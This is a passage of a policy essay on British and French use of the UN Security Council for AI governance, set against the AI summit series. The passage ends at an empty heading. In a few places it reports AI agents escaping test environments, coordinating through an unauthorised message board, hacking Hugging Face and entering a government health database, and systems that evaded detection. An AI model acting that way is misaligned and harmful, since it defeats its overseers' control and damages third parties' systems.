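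Britain was the only permanent member whose speaker did not mention the Paris summit. France praised the summit, Russia attacked it, and China's representative said that China had attended. The American chargé d'affaires cited Vance's speech there, although the United States, like Britain, had refused to sign the summit's statement. Britain's refusal to sign therefore doesn't fully explain its silence.

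Britain's representative most likely avoided mentioning Paris out of tact, since France had helped to organise the meeting and any mention of it would have reminded the audience of the quarrel. But he also left out Bletchley and Seoul. He credited Britain with the safety report without mentioning the summit that had commissioned it, and was confident that initiatives like those he had described would "lay the foundations" for discussions in the UN.

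He also said that "new initiatives" must complement existing efforts. He may have been hinting that the UN's scientific panel should not duplicate the safety report, but he named neither in that sentence. He welcomed the Global Digital Compact in general terms but, unlike France, did not ask for its two new bodies to start work soon.

### South Korea's open debate in September

South Korea brought the subject back to the Council on 24 September 2025, during the week national leaders gather for the General Assembly. This was the Council's third formal meeting on AI and its first open debate on the subject. The United Nations lists a second sitting the next day, and the two together lasted more than six hours.

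South Korea asked in its concept note how the Council could strengthen initiatives on responsible AI, both in the UN and outside it, according to Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In his statement, President Lee mentioned the AI summit and the REAIM summit that South Korea had hosted in 2024. The clearest example of a host using a Council presidency to promote its summits is therefore South Korea, an elected member, rather than Britain or France.

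The two expert briefers spoke about very different problems. Bengio, speaking by video, said that if current trends continued, some AI systems could surpass most people at most cognitive tasks in as little as five years. He added that scientists still did not know how to build AI that would reliably follow instructions and avoid harming people.

He chose three risks from the safety report for the Council:

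- A few companies or countries might gain an economic, political or military advantage over everyone else.
- Criminals or hostile groups might use AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or spread disinformation.
- Humans might lose control of advanced systems, in the worst case irreversibly.

Bengio wanted governments to agree on "red lines" that no developer may cross. He also wanted investment in verification, technical ways for states that distrust each other to check that everyone is keeping an agreement, as they do with nuclear weapons. The Security Council gave his report more prominence than the Paris summit had.

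Yejin Choi, a computer scientist at Stanford University, was more concerned about who gets to build AI. She asked for smaller models that need less data and computing power, shared public infrastructure, and systems that work well in languages other than English. Her proposals resembled the aims of Current AI.

### Lammy and superintelligence

Britain sent its deputy prime minister, David Lammy. His speech, *We must ensure AI strengthens peace and security*, was the most alarmed that a British representative had given to the Council about AI. Nine months earlier, Kariuki had talked mostly about opportunities. Lammy said that "superintelligence is on the horizon", meaning AI more capable than people. He said that everyone, including terrorists, already carried "superhuman expertise" in their smartphones.

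He then said AI could improve logistics, analysis of public feeling and early warning in peacekeeping. He warned that in armed conflict it could give "malign actors" access to new chemical and biological weapons and spread disinformation. He also warned of miscalculation, unintended escalation and chatbots stirring up conflict.

Lammy's line about weapons matters because the signatories in Paris had dropped the Bletchley warning about biology. In the Security Council he raised one of the hard security questions that Britain had found missing from the Paris text, which is some evidence for the separate-tracks reading.

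But Lammy gave the subject one line and did not ask the Council to act on it. He did not respond to Bengio's proposals on red lines and verification. He also left out Bengio's third risk, loss of control, which Britain had made a prominent concern at Bletchley. The superintelligence he described would act "on our behalf", so it would be dangerous in the wrong hands but would still do what it was told.

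Lammy welcomed Guterres's report on military AI as a chance to build "new safeguards and guardrails" and to reaffirm international law. He did not say whether Britain supported the report's main recommendation, a dedicated process open to all states. He also did not mention autonomous weapons or human control over nuclear weapons, although Guterres had just raised both again.

Lammy said that the only way forward was "resilience", which he defined as learning to use AI tools and building them safely into society. He gave two British examples, the AI Security Institute and the International AI Safety Report. The government had renamed the institute from the AI Safety Institute earlier that year. He said that it had more dedicated researchers than any similar body in the world, and that the report's secretariat was in Britain.

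These are the two lasting results of Bletchley, and Kariuki had mentioned neither in December. Lammy featured both prominently, but he did not name Bletchley or any other summit, including the one India was preparing for early 2026. Nor did he mention the scientific panel and global dialogue that the General Assembly had created four weeks earlier. He had little time, but he did say that AI might add the equivalent of "a new Japan" to the world's electricity consumption.

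In 2023 Cleverly told the Council that governments would take decisions at Britain's summit. Lammy ended by saying that countries must act together "here at the United Nations", but he did not say which part of the UN should act or what it should do. By then Britain was using the Council to present its own expertise, no longer to send other governments to a summit.

### France on rules and the Council's role

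France sent a diplomat, whom the United Nations' press summary of the first sitting, *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*, identifies only as "France's delegate". Of the fifteen Council members, only France, Denmark and Russia did not send a president, a minister or another senior official from their capital. So although France had hosted the most recent AI summit, it was less visible than Britain, which had refused to sign that summit's statement.

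But his speech was more specific than Lammy's. He first described how AI could help UN missions plan, train, protect civilians and reduce their environmental impact. France supported Unite Aware, a platform that helps missions make decisions, and early-warning systems for an African programme called Silencing the Guns.

He then said it must be possible to regulate the use of AI in matters of peace and security, citing disinformation, cyberattacks and weapons as the reasons. He wanted other bodies to do most of the work. He said the experts in Geneva should continue to prepare an international instrument on autonomous weapons, and the General Assembly should keep assessing military AI more broadly. France would also continue its work in the European Union, the Council of Europe and REAIM.

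France had already submitted a paper to Guterres that helps make sense of having two UN tracks for military AI. In it, France noted that armed forces can use AI for planning, intelligence, logistics, cyber defence and medical care, as well as in autonomous weapons. The group in Geneva deals only with autonomous weapons.

The French delegate said he fully agreed with Guterres that no autonomous weapon operating "without any human control" should make life-and-death decisions. He was repeating the formula of the Paris declaration, though he did not mention it. But Guterres also wanted a binding treaty by 2026 and human judgement in every use of force. France wanted the Geneva group to continue beyond 2026 and repeated only the narrower principle, which allows weapons under some human control.

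In the third part of the speech, on governance as a whole, the delegate warned that competing sets of rules would create new rivalries and widen the gap between rich and poor countries. He said governments must build "a common governance architecture" based on international law and human rights. He looked to the General Assembly's panel and dialogue to help do this, and wanted both to start work quickly. He cited the Paris summit as the starting point for AI that is trustworthy, inclusive and environmentally sustainable.

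According to the United Nations transcript, he said that the Security Council had "a specific role to play". He said it should act consistently with other processes, at the UN or elsewhere, and add something useful on matters within its mandate, such as conflict prevention, peacekeeping and peacebuilding.

France sent autonomous weapons and military command to Geneva, the General Assembly and REAIM, and left the Council with the UN's own missions and the prevention of conflict. This was the clearest division of labour that either country had yet given the Council. It supports the separate-tracks reading, but unexpectedly suggests that the Council's separate task was not AI in war.

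Other speakers wanted a larger role for the Council. Slovenia asked for regular briefings by the Secretary-General on AI developments that affect peace. Poland, which is not a Council member, thought the Council could lead in writing rules for AI in armed conflict and enforce limits on its use. Neither Britain nor France had supported such ideas.

### Russia's attack on the summits

Russia had objected in 2023 to the Council discussing AI. In April and September 2025 it also attacked the AI summits directly, and treated the summits and the Council's discussions as parts of one Western plan.

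In April the Russian representative called the Paris summit "a limited closed format" to which most developing countries had not been invited, and said that even referring to it was unacceptable. She claimed that half of the states there had declined to sign the final declaration. In September her colleague criticised the Paris, Seoul and Bletchley summits in almost the same terms. He argued that Western states had an "unnatural overrepresentation" in the Security Council and might use it to present their own rules on AI as international standards, which would let a small group of countries decide which uses of AI were responsible.

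This charge is partly right. The hosts controlled the invitations, and only 28 countries signed at Bletchley, so most developing countries were absent. The charge best fits the leaders' declaration in Seoul, because its eleven signatories were Western governments and their close partners.

The Paris summit is a weaker example. More than 100 countries took part, and the UN has 193 members. Russia's claim that most developing countries were left out could be true, since most of the absent countries were probably developing ones, but proving it would require a full list of invitations. Calling the summit Western is harder to defend, because India co-chaired it and China signed its statement while Britain and the United States refused.

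Russia's claim that half of the states had declined to sign was exaggerated but not absurd. In the end 62 states signed, and France had counted 100 participating countries. That count seems to have included researchers, companies and civil society groups, so some countries may have been counted without a government there to sign. It is unclear how many governments declined.

In September the Russian representative also confused two kinds of summit. He complained of closed meetings on the "responsible military use" of AI and gave Seoul, Bletchley and Paris as examples, but the main texts of those three summits do not cover military AI. His description fits REAIM, which held its own meeting in Seoul in 2024, and the separate Paris declaration on weapons. The mistake made it easier for him to argue that the summits were competing with the official weapons talks in Geneva.

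Russia had better evidence for its claim that governments were carrying the work of the summits into the Council. The organisers of the April meeting had asked the Council to respond to outside initiatives, and South Korea asked a similar question in September. But Britain, which had started the summit series, named none of the summits at either meeting. France's requests to the Council were modest. Western states could not have imposed rules there anyway, because France, Britain, the United States, Denmark, Greece and Slovenia held six of the fifteen seats, a resolution needs nine votes, and Russia has a veto.

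Some developing countries shared part of Russia's complaint. In April, Pakistan warned against "inequitable forums with select representation". Somalia said developing nations must help write the rules, and Sierra Leone worried that a few countries and companies controlled both the technology and its regulation. None of the three named the summits. In September, Somalia and Sierra Leone also wanted the Security Council to promote standards or safeguards for AI, so they did not accept Russia's view that the Council should leave the subject alone.

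France spoke immediately after Russia at both meetings, which gave it a good opportunity to reply, but it did not answer the charge directly either time. In April its speech mentioned 100 countries and "inclusive discussions", but not how France had chosen its guests or why many governments had not signed. In September its delegate simply said that the Council had a role. Both French speakers were probably reading prepared texts. The speaking order in September seems to have followed rank, so France probably came next by coincidence.

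Other countries gave France better support. China's statement in April that it had attended the Paris summit made it harder to present the event as a Western club. In September the Greek prime minister, Kyriakos Mitsotakis, credited the summit, along with REAIM and the American-led declaration, with helping to develop norms for AI. In *UNSC Open Debate on 'Artificial Intelligence and International Peace and Security'*, George (2025), speaking for India, recalled that Modi had used the Paris summit to call for governance that would make the benefits of AI accessible to all. India had co-chaired the summit, so it had an interest in defending it. It was not a Council member and could speak only because South Korea had chosen an open debate.

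### The American and Chinese positions

By September 2025 the permanent members disagreed about more than the summits.

| Permanent member | AI summits | Role of the Security Council | UN panel and dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Named none | No specific task | Not mentioned |
| China | Named none | "Indispensable" in AI governance | Welcomed both |
| France | Built on Paris | Conflict prevention, peacekeeping and peacebuilding | Wanted both to start quickly |
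| Russia | Attacked Bletchley, Seoul and Paris | Discussion has "clear limitations" | Welcomed both |
| United States | Named none | No specific task | Not mentioned, but opposed central control of AI |

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the Council that the United States "totally" rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control" over AI, according to the United Nations transcript. In his view, heavy regulation would stifle innovation and make tyranny more likely. He wanted his government to export complete packages of American AI technology to its partners, and asked the other Council members to promote prosperity and security through similar deals.

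Britain and France had not taken up Blinken's idea of Council-backed norms on AI while the United States still supported it. After Kratsios's speech, a Council resolution setting rules for AI would have risked an American veto as well as a Russian one.

France had more to lose from this change than Britain. The French delegate asked for a common governance architecture shortly after Kratsios had rejected any such architecture, and did not respond to him. Kratsios also dismissed "ideological fixations" on social equity and climate, two of the main themes of the Paris summit. France could still pursue its aims in the General Assembly, where the United States has no veto, and so had another reason to emphasise the panel and the dialogue and to ask little of the Council.

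Britain and the United States gave very different accounts of AI's dangers. Kratsios described "so-called existential risk" as a fixation, although Bengio had just told the Council that AI might put all of humanity in danger. Lammy had praised Bengio's report and spoken of superintelligence. The two governments were closer on institutions. Britain's AI Security Institute is a national body, and the safety report has no authority over anyone. Lammy had not asked for a new international organisation or mentioned the two that the Assembly had just created. There is no evidence that he was avoiding a dispute with Washington, but his speech contained no proposal that Kratsios was bound to oppose.

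China took almost the opposite position to the United States. Ma Zhaoxu, its executive vice-minister of foreign affairs, said the Council had an indispensable role in advancing AI governance and managing new kinds of security risk. He supported the use of AI in peacekeeping and peacebuilding. He also asked the Council to pay attention to the misuse of AI by terrorists, extremists and criminal networks, and to promote a joint international response.

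This went further than anything Britain or France had proposed for the Council. Each also had some common ground with China. France and China both backed the panel and the dialogue, and both opposed lethal weapons that operate without human control. Ma's concern about terrorists and criminals resembled Lammy's about "malign actors", and would have been a natural subject for British and Chinese cooperation. Lammy, who spoke before Ma, did not suggest working with China, and Ma did not refer to Britain.

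But China's support for the Council did not extend to the European summits. In April its representative mentioned the Paris summit, then immediately invited everyone to China's own World AI Conference in Shanghai. Ma later promoted the same conference and China's proposal for a global AI cooperation organisation. He also criticised countries that drew ideological lines and put "high fences around a small yard", a reference to American restrictions on technology exports.

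A narrow text about the UN's own missions would probably have had the best chance of any AI text of passing the Council in 2025. Britain, China and France spoke in favour of using AI in those missions, and in April the United States encouraged peacekeepers to use technology for early warning and protecting civilians. Russia was the obstacle even to this, because its representative told the April meeting that the link between AI and peacekeeping was "artificial".

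## The 2026 summit in India, the UN's Global Dialogue and the two countries' Council presidencies

Britain presided over the Security Council in February 2026 and France in September, and each could choose a theme for its presidency. Britain scheduled no meeting on AI. France first planned only an informal discussion of AI in peace work, then added a ministerial meeting on the dangers of the most advanced systems, with the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic among the speakers.

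### Britain's February presidency

Kariuki, who had spoken for Britain at the American meeting on AI in 2024, presented the February programme to journalists. According to the United Nations' *Press Conference by Security Council President on Work Programme for February*, he wanted a presidency "tightly focused on the Council's core role" and named the conflicts in Gaza, Sudan and Ukraine as its targets.

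Most of the meetings Britain assigned to its ministers were already on the Council's calendar. According to Security Council Report's *Security Council Programme of Work for February 2026* (2026), the foreign secretary, Yvette Cooper, was expected to chair two "mandated" meetings, which earlier Council decisions require. Its *February 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) identifies them as the regular briefing on Sudan and the monthly meeting on the Middle East. Kariuki also announced that another minister, Stephen Doughty, would chair a meeting on 24 February for the fourth anniversary of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. A junior minister, Chris Elmore, was to chair a briefing on terrorism. Most other business was routine, such as the annual briefing by UN police commissioners and meetings on Yemen, South Sudan and the Central African Republic.

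AI had been the centrepiece of the British presidency in July 2023, but it was not a theme in February, and Kariuki did not raise it at the press conference. Speakers may still have mentioned it that month, most likely in the briefing on terrorism. The programme was built around three wars, so it is weak evidence of what the government thought of AI, and Britain was busy with the subject elsewhere that month.

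### The summit in New Delhi

India opened the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi on 16 February, in the middle of Britain's month as president of the Security Council. Macron attended, and Lammy led the British delegation. More than 80 countries endorsed the final declaration, including Britain, France, China and the United States.

Britain signed the New Delhi declaration a year after refusing to sign the Paris statement, which makes its explanation for that refusal harder to accept. The government had complained that the Paris statement was too vague on governance and too weak on national security. The New Delhi declaration was also voluntary, and its signatories were more concerned with spreading AI and its economic benefits than with national security. Objections strong enough to stop Britain from signing in 2025 should also have made it hesitate in 2026.

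The United States had also refused the Paris text in 2025, but it accepted the New Delhi one, so Britain could no longer refuse alongside it. This fits the view that the American refusal in Paris made Britain's easier, although it doesn't prove it. Britain also had less reason to object in New Delhi because it was building closer trade ties with India, the host.

Switzerland agreed to host the next summit, in Geneva in 2027. It had drafted the Security Council's 2024 presidential statement on scientific developments while serving as an elected member.

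### France in the chair of the G7

France also chaired the G7 in 2026. Its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, met his counterparts in Munich on 14 February, two days before the New Delhi summit opened. At a press conference afterwards, he said the presidency would take up reducing global economic imbalances and renewing partnerships with developing countries (Barrot 2026, *Conférence de presse de M. Jean-Noël Barrot*).

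Neither is about AI, though Macron said in New Delhi that protecting children from AI and digital abuse would be one of the French presidency's priorities. That is a consumer protection issue rather than an international security one, and it was quite different from the subject France took to the Security Council that September.

### The UN's own bodies begin work

The General Assembly appointed the 40 members of its Scientific Panel in February, with the United States voting against. The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance followed in Geneva in July. France, unlike Britain, had pressed in the Council for both the panel and the dialogue.

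Bengio became co-chair of the Scientific Panel, though officials still knew him best for the report that Britain had commissioned at Bletchley. His involvement in both reduced the potential for rivalry between the panel and the report.

In September, as the General Assembly opened, the panel published a brief on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) and the risk that they act against their developers' intentions. It described an incident from July. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), a group of agents built by OpenAI broke out of their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The brief was the first UN scientific account of this kind that governments could cite in the Council.

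In the same month as the Geneva dialogue, Cooper made Britain's most forceful public case for international rules. The Star's *AI poses biggest security challenge of decade, UK’s Cooper warns* (2026) reported her view that AI might become the "greatest security challenge of the next decade". She compared it to nuclear weapons, on which governments had reached agreement only after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and wanted guardrails before a comparable disaster.

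Cooper argued that Britain was well placed to bring countries together. Her evidence, according to The Next Web's *UK’s Cooper warns of an AI ‘Hiroshima’ and calls for global rules*, included the 2023 summit and the work of British bodies on technical safeguards. The article objected that global rules would need American and Chinese agreement, yet Cooper herself expected the United States to do less as a global referee. It also treated her essay as a bid for position, since Labour was about to change its leader. Andy Burnham became prime minister soon afterwards, and by September Cooper was no longer foreign secretary.

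### What France planned for September

AI came up at four Security Council events in the autumn of 2026, three of them under the French presidency.

| Date | Event | Convened by | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early September | Informal interactive dialogue | France and Latvia | AI in conflict resolution |
| 11 September | Briefing | France | Terrorism, with emphasis on new technologies |
| 23 September | Ministerial briefing | France | Risks of frontier AI |
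| 24 November | High-level open debate | Latvia | Resolving conflicts amid rapid technological change |

Jérôme Bonnafont, the French ambassador, introduced the programme at the start of the month. According to the automatic transcript published by the United Nations (2026), he divided the work into regular meetings on particular countries, decisions such as renewing sanctions on Sudan, and thematic debates. The first thematic event was the dialogue with Latvia, set for the following day. Bonnafont suggested it might cover ceasefire monitoring, peacekeeping and the fight against disinformation.

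This was close to the role France had given the Council a year earlier. France had at first chosen an informal interactive dialogue, a format even less public than the Arria-formula meeting of April 2025. Such dialogues take place in private and leave no official record.

The meeting on 11 September marked 25 years since the attacks on New York and Washington. According to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026), the briefers were expected to focus on militants' use of AI, drones and encrypted platforms to recruit people and plan attacks. Members were due to adopt a presidential statement, the Council's first on terrorism in five years. Negotiations on the text had reportedly been tense, partly because of the wording on new technology.

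The Council's members found it difficult to agree on a passage about technology in that negotiation, even though terrorism is one of the few subjects on which all five permanent members accept that the Council has a central role. China had also asked the Council in 2025 to address the misuse of AI by terrorists. A statement on AI itself would have needed the same unanimity, on a subject where the Council's role was less established.

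Bonnafont did not announce the ministerial meeting on frontier AI. By tradition the Council leaves room for the General Assembly in the week when national leaders speak there. The programme for that week had one unconfirmed slot, which he expected to go to Ukraine. He did say, in answer to a later question, that new technologies were fuelling new threats to peace and that these were on France's agenda.

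The first press reports of the extra meeting came two weeks later. Estado de Minas carried a 14 September story from the news agency AFP, *Conselho de Segurança da ONU terá reunião sobre inteligência artificial* (2026). The following day, Journal du Net's *Le Conseil de sécurité de l'ONU devrait se réunir la semaine prochaine* (2026) presented France as the country pushing AI up the UN's agenda, while governments still disagreed about regulation.

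### The meeting on frontier AI

Barrot chaired the meeting on 23 September. The Center on International Cooperation, a research centre at New York University, describes it as the Council's first to focus specifically on the safety of increasingly capable systems, including the possible loss of human control. Bengio had raised that danger with members in 2025, and Britain had mentioned it in passing in 2023, but no presidency had made it the main subject.

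France argued that AI was giving more people access to "dual-use" expertise in cyber operations, biology and chemistry, meaning knowledge that can serve peaceful or harmful ends. It concluded that frontier AI was within the Council's remit. Britain had made much the same case in its 2023 concept note.

France invited Bengio to speak first in the Security Council nineteen months after the organisers of the Paris summit had left him out of the official programme. The Brussels Times' *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026) lists the other briefers as Sam Altman of OpenAI, who came in person, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, who spoke by video. In July, runaway OpenAI agents had targeted Hugging Face.

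Bengio told the Council that some leading companies' systems had acted against instructions and tried to avoid detection. He named the same three threats as he had a year earlier. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he pointed out that the companies themselves admitted the risk of catastrophe, and that he called for licensing of frontier AI. Licensing would go well beyond anything agreed at a summit, since the companies' promises in Seoul were voluntary.

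The executives also wanted governments to do more, though they asked for less than Bengio. Their proposals, as summarised in Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), overlapped in several places:

- Altman wanted common standards for measuring what frontier systems can do and how dangerous they are.
- He also wanted fast reporting of AI incidents, and secure channels through which governments and operators of critical infrastructure could warn one another. Bengio proposed a shared definition of an incident and a common system for reporting them.
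- Amodei suggested narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.
- He also proposed ways for states to evaluate frontier systems and verify what others were doing.

Little of this requires the Security Council. A ban on AI-assisted biological weapons would suit it best, because the Council already used its binding powers in resolution 1540 of 2004 to require states to keep weapons of mass destruction away from armed groups. There is no sign that France or Britain proposed extending that model to AI.

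Barrot said that companies should not develop AI's capabilities faster than people could learn to understand, assess and control the risks, according to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a Chinese-language report for Xinhua (Shang and Tan, 2026). He urged countries to write rules together within the UN, strengthen oversight and establish a global mechanism for governing AI. France had been asking for a common framework since 2024, but in Paris and in its earlier Council speeches it had mostly justified common rules by the need to share AI's benefits and avoid competing regulations. Barrot now justified them by the danger that AI would advance faster than people could control it.

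Britain also sent its foreign secretary, Miliband, so this was the first Council meeting on AI at which ministers of that rank represented both countries. He said governments had to make AI safe, make AI companies more transparent and prepare better for accidents. He argued that countries could enjoy the full benefits of AI only with regulation. Lammy had concentrated on misuse a year earlier, but Miliband returned to the concerns of the Bletchley summit by emphasising accidents and the companies.

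Britain and France were closer on the nature of the problem than at any time since 2023, and both were at odds with the United States. Kratsios, again speaking for Washington, said that rapid progress was no reason to pause. He warned that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", which Barrot, in the chair, had just recommended.

Fu Cong of China called for solidarity and for equal attention to development and security. Russia's deputy ambassador agreed that human control came first but said each state should decide on its own controls. He wanted any dialogue to be inclusive, based on consensus and between governments. The last condition may have been a comment on a meeting where three of the four briefers were company executives. It would also exclude the format of the AI summits.

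France had chosen a briefing, as Britain had in 2023, so states outside the Council did not get to speak. That same day in New York, the prime minister of Australia, which was not on the Council, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. An open debate would have let Australia describe the incident to the Council, though it would have taken much longer in the UN's busiest week.

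Shang and Tan mention no resolution or statement from the meeting. France could hardly have obtained one along the lines Barrot described, because a presidential statement would have required American and Russian consent, and both governments had just rejected international control of AI, though for different reasons. The French foreign ministry was still pleased enough with the meeting for Barrot to revisit it in late October in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (Puel, 2026). The introduction describes the meeting as unprecedented for the Council.

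### Britain looks to the G20

The evening before the Council meeting, Burnham gave his first speech to the General Assembly as prime minister. He announced that he would put AI at the centre of Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. The G20 consists of nineteen countries, the European Union and the African Union, and includes all five permanent members of the Council.

Burnham wanted its members to agree on shared global principles and standards, according to B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026). These would give governments the transparency and access they needed to prepare for risks and keep development safe. Miliband made the same points about transparency and preparedness in the Council the next day. Britain took the same message to two UN chambers within a day, but it hoped to reach agreement outside the UN.

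In July 2023, Cleverly had done something similar with the Bletchley summit. The G20 is a better answer to the complaint about exclusive clubs, since Britain can't choose its members and Russia is one of them. But most of the 193 UN members have no seat of their own in the G20.

In the official text of *PM speech at UNGA*, Burnham (2026) also treated AI as a weapon in the hands of hostile states. He said Russian agencies had used bots, fake websites and forged British branding to spread lies, and that AI would "multiply the threat". His response was a new National Centre for Information Defence and an offer to share British experience with other countries facing elections. France had brought the same problem to the Council in 2023, but Burnham did not ask the Council to take part in his response.

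In its publicity for the trip, *Prime Minister drives global work on artificial intelligence at UNGA* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office paired Britain's AI diplomacy with the news that Britain had fired an American torpedo from an undersea drone built in Plymouth. Officials presented the firing as Britain and the United States joining forces on fast-moving technology. On military systems, at least, Britain was working closely with the government that had most firmly rejected global rules.

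The government had still given few details of its G20 plan by the end of November. Victoria Collins, a Liberal Democrat MP, asked which aspects of AI security it would prioritise, and whether they would include AI-enabled cyberattacks and threats to critical infrastructure. In a written answer published by UK Parliament on 27 November, Elmore repeated that AI would be at the heart of the presidency and promised cooperation on "both opportunities and risks". He named none of the subjects she had listed, and said details would come after the G20 summit in Miami.

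Three days later Burnham was more definite about the principle he wanted. He told a committee of senior MPs that countries must urgently agree that humans should always keep control of AI systems, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Human control was now the government's main international demand on AI, although British speeches in the Council in 2024 and 2025 had not mentioned loss of control.

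Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, published by the London think tank Chatham House, agrees that Britain can use the G20 to seek safeguards against loss of control, but only with the support of the United States and China. Washington looks harder to persuade than Beijing, given what Kratsios said in September. The Center on International Cooperation did find one encouraging sign that month, a narrow American-Chinese deal on AI incidents. The two governments had reached it outside the G20, the summits and the Council, and it was probably possible because it was narrow.

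### Latvia's debate in November

Latvia, an elected member, held the presidency in November and returned to its early September subject of AI in war, which the French meeting had largely left aside. Its president addressed a high-level open debate on resolving conflicts in an age of rapid technological change (Rinkēvičs, 2026, *Valsts prezidenta Edgara Rinkēviča paziņojums Latvijas Republikas vārdā*). Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) for 24 November describes a discussion of drones, disinformation and AI that helps select targets. Guterres told the ambassadors that "killer robots must have no place in our future".

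In 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for a treaty on autonomous weapons. As in 2025, an elected member gave the wider UN membership a chance to speak about AI in the Council, while the permanent members' formal meetings on the subject were all briefings.

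## Three readings of how Britain and France use the Council

The Security Council held four formal meetings devoted to AI between July 2023 and September 2026. Britain convened one, France convened another, and both spoke at all four. These meetings and two informal ones provide enough evidence to check the three readings against what each government did, but far too little for statistical analysis.

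### Turning the readings into tests

If Britain and France use the Council to support the summits, their speakers can be expected to mention the summits there and cite their results, such as the declarations, the British institute and the safety report. They would do this for summits hosted by others too. A government that mentions only its own summit is promoting itself, which may or may not help the series.

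For the Council to compete with the summits, it would have to do some of their work, and speeches alone would not do that. If this reading is right, we would expect Britain or France to have asked for Council texts, mandates or bodies that duplicate that work.

If Britain and France treat the Council and the summits as separate tracks, their speeches in the Council should keep to weapons, peacekeeping and disinformation, and leave the most advanced civil models to the summits. Speeches about those models, or the companies that build them, are evidence against this reading. Speeches about cyberattacks and biological weapons are weak evidence because both tracks cover those subjects.

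The table applies these tests to meetings mainly about AI. It leaves out the Swiss briefing on science in October 2024 and Latvia's debate in November 2026, where AI was one subject among several. It also omits Switzerland's May 2024 Arria-formula meeting on AI in peace operations, which is mentioned in the Security Council's record of the December 2024 briefing. France does not appear to have published a statement from the December 2023 meeting, so that date has only a British row.

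| Meeting | Country | Cited its own summit | Cited the other's summit | Request to the Council | Wider UN bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2023, briefing | Britain | Yes | None planned yet | Consider AI in mandates and resolutions (concept note only) | Did not respond to the proposed UN entity |
| 18 July 2023, briefing | France | None planned yet | No | None | Praised the UN framework, but did not take up the proposed entity |
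| 19 December 2023, Arria-formula | Britain | Yes | No | None | Supported a UN code of conduct on online information |
| 19 December 2024, briefing | Britain | Yes, as a "United Kingdom-initiated" series | Not by name | None | Praised the Global Digital Compact |
| 19 December 2024, briefing | France | Yes | No | Consider AI in peacekeeping and sanctions work | Praised the Compact |
| April 2025, Arria-formula | Britain | No, but cited the safety report | No | None | Praised the Compact |
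| April 2025, Arria-formula | France | Yes | No | Make better use of AI in missions and sanctions work | Backed the panel and the dialogue |
| 24 September 2025, open debate | Britain | No, but cited the institute and the safety report | No | None | Did not mention the panel or the dialogue |
| 24 September 2025, open debate | France | Yes | No | Add value within its mandate | Backed the panel and the dialogue |
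| 23 September 2026, briefing | Britain | Not reported | Not reported | None reported | Not reported |
| 23 September 2026, briefing | France | Not reported | Not reported | None reported | Wanted common rules written within the UN |

The entries for September 2026 come from press reports that give each speech only a sentence or two, so a minister may have addressed a topic marked "Not reported".

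### Each host and its own summit

France had four recorded opportunities to mention a British summit and Britain had at least three to mention the Paris one, but neither did. Kariuki came closest in December 2024, when he referred to the "UK-initiated" series. By then the series included Seoul and was about to include Paris, so he acknowledged the French summit only as part of something Britain had started. At the same meeting, Dharmadhikari welcomed the Council's discussions since its "first meeting on the subject in July 2023" but did not say who had convened that first meeting.

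Other countries also used Council meetings to promote their own AI initiatives, so Britain and France doing the same is weak evidence of rivalry. In July 2023, according to the UN Security Council's record, Japan promoted the G7 process it had launched in Hiroshima, Switzerland promoted an AI summit it had just helped to organise in Geneva, and the United States promoted its draft declaration on military AI. At the December 2024 meeting, Russia announced an AI network for the BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, and mentioned its own conference in Moscow.

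South Korea is the best comparison, because it too had hosted one of the summits. Its speakers named the Seoul summit in April and September 2025, but not Bletchley or Paris. Panama's representative, whose country had not hosted a summit, listed Seoul, Hiroshima and Paris in April 2025, according to the United Nations transcript.

It is normal for a British or French speaker to advertise a national summit, because most governments use their five minutes or so to talk about what they have done themselves. Their silence about each other is a little more interesting, because both mentioned other countries' projects. Britain cited the American-led declaration on military AI, and France cited REAIM, which it credited to South Korea and the Netherlands. But the statement that France steered through its own summit praised Bletchley by name, so France had no general policy of ignoring the British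 event.

### The case for support

The political scientist Inis Claude made the best general argument for this reading in *Collective Legitimization as a Political Function of the United Nations* (1966). He argued that governments value the UN partly because it can approve or disapprove of what they do, whether or not it can enforce its judgments. That approval is clearly useful to a government that chooses who attends its summit. On this view, Cleverly and Dharmadhikari gained something by presenting their summits to the Council's fifteen members as a response to threats to peace, even if the Council adopted nothing.

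Huw Roberts, Emmie Hine and colleagues similarly argued in *Global AI Governance* (2024) that governments would do better to strengthen and coordinate existing institutions than to create one central body. They described those institutions as a weak "regime complex", a set of overlapping institutions with none in charge of the rest. A government that agreed would want to carry results from one forum to another. France did so in April 2025, when it presented Current AI and the Paris declaration on weapons to Council members, and Britain did so with the safety report.

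Russia makes the same case as an accusation. Its representative told the April 2025 meeting that the organisers' main purpose was to promote one approach to AI, that of the leading developers. Russia had its own reasons for saying so, but on the support reading, Britain and France do carry ideas from the summits into the Council.

The timing also fits this reading. Britain gave its summit the most attention in the Council fifteen weeks before it opened, and France less than eight weeks before its own.

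The Indian summit fits this reading least well. In September 2025 it was five months away, and neither Lammy nor the French delegate mentioned it in the Council, although France had co-chaired the previous summit with India. Britain's crowded Council presidency is a reasonable excuse for holding no meeting on AI during the summit in February 2026, but mentioning the summit in the September speeches would have taken only a sentence. The two governments have supported their own summits in the Council, but there is much less evidence that they have supported the summit series as a whole.

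### The case for competition

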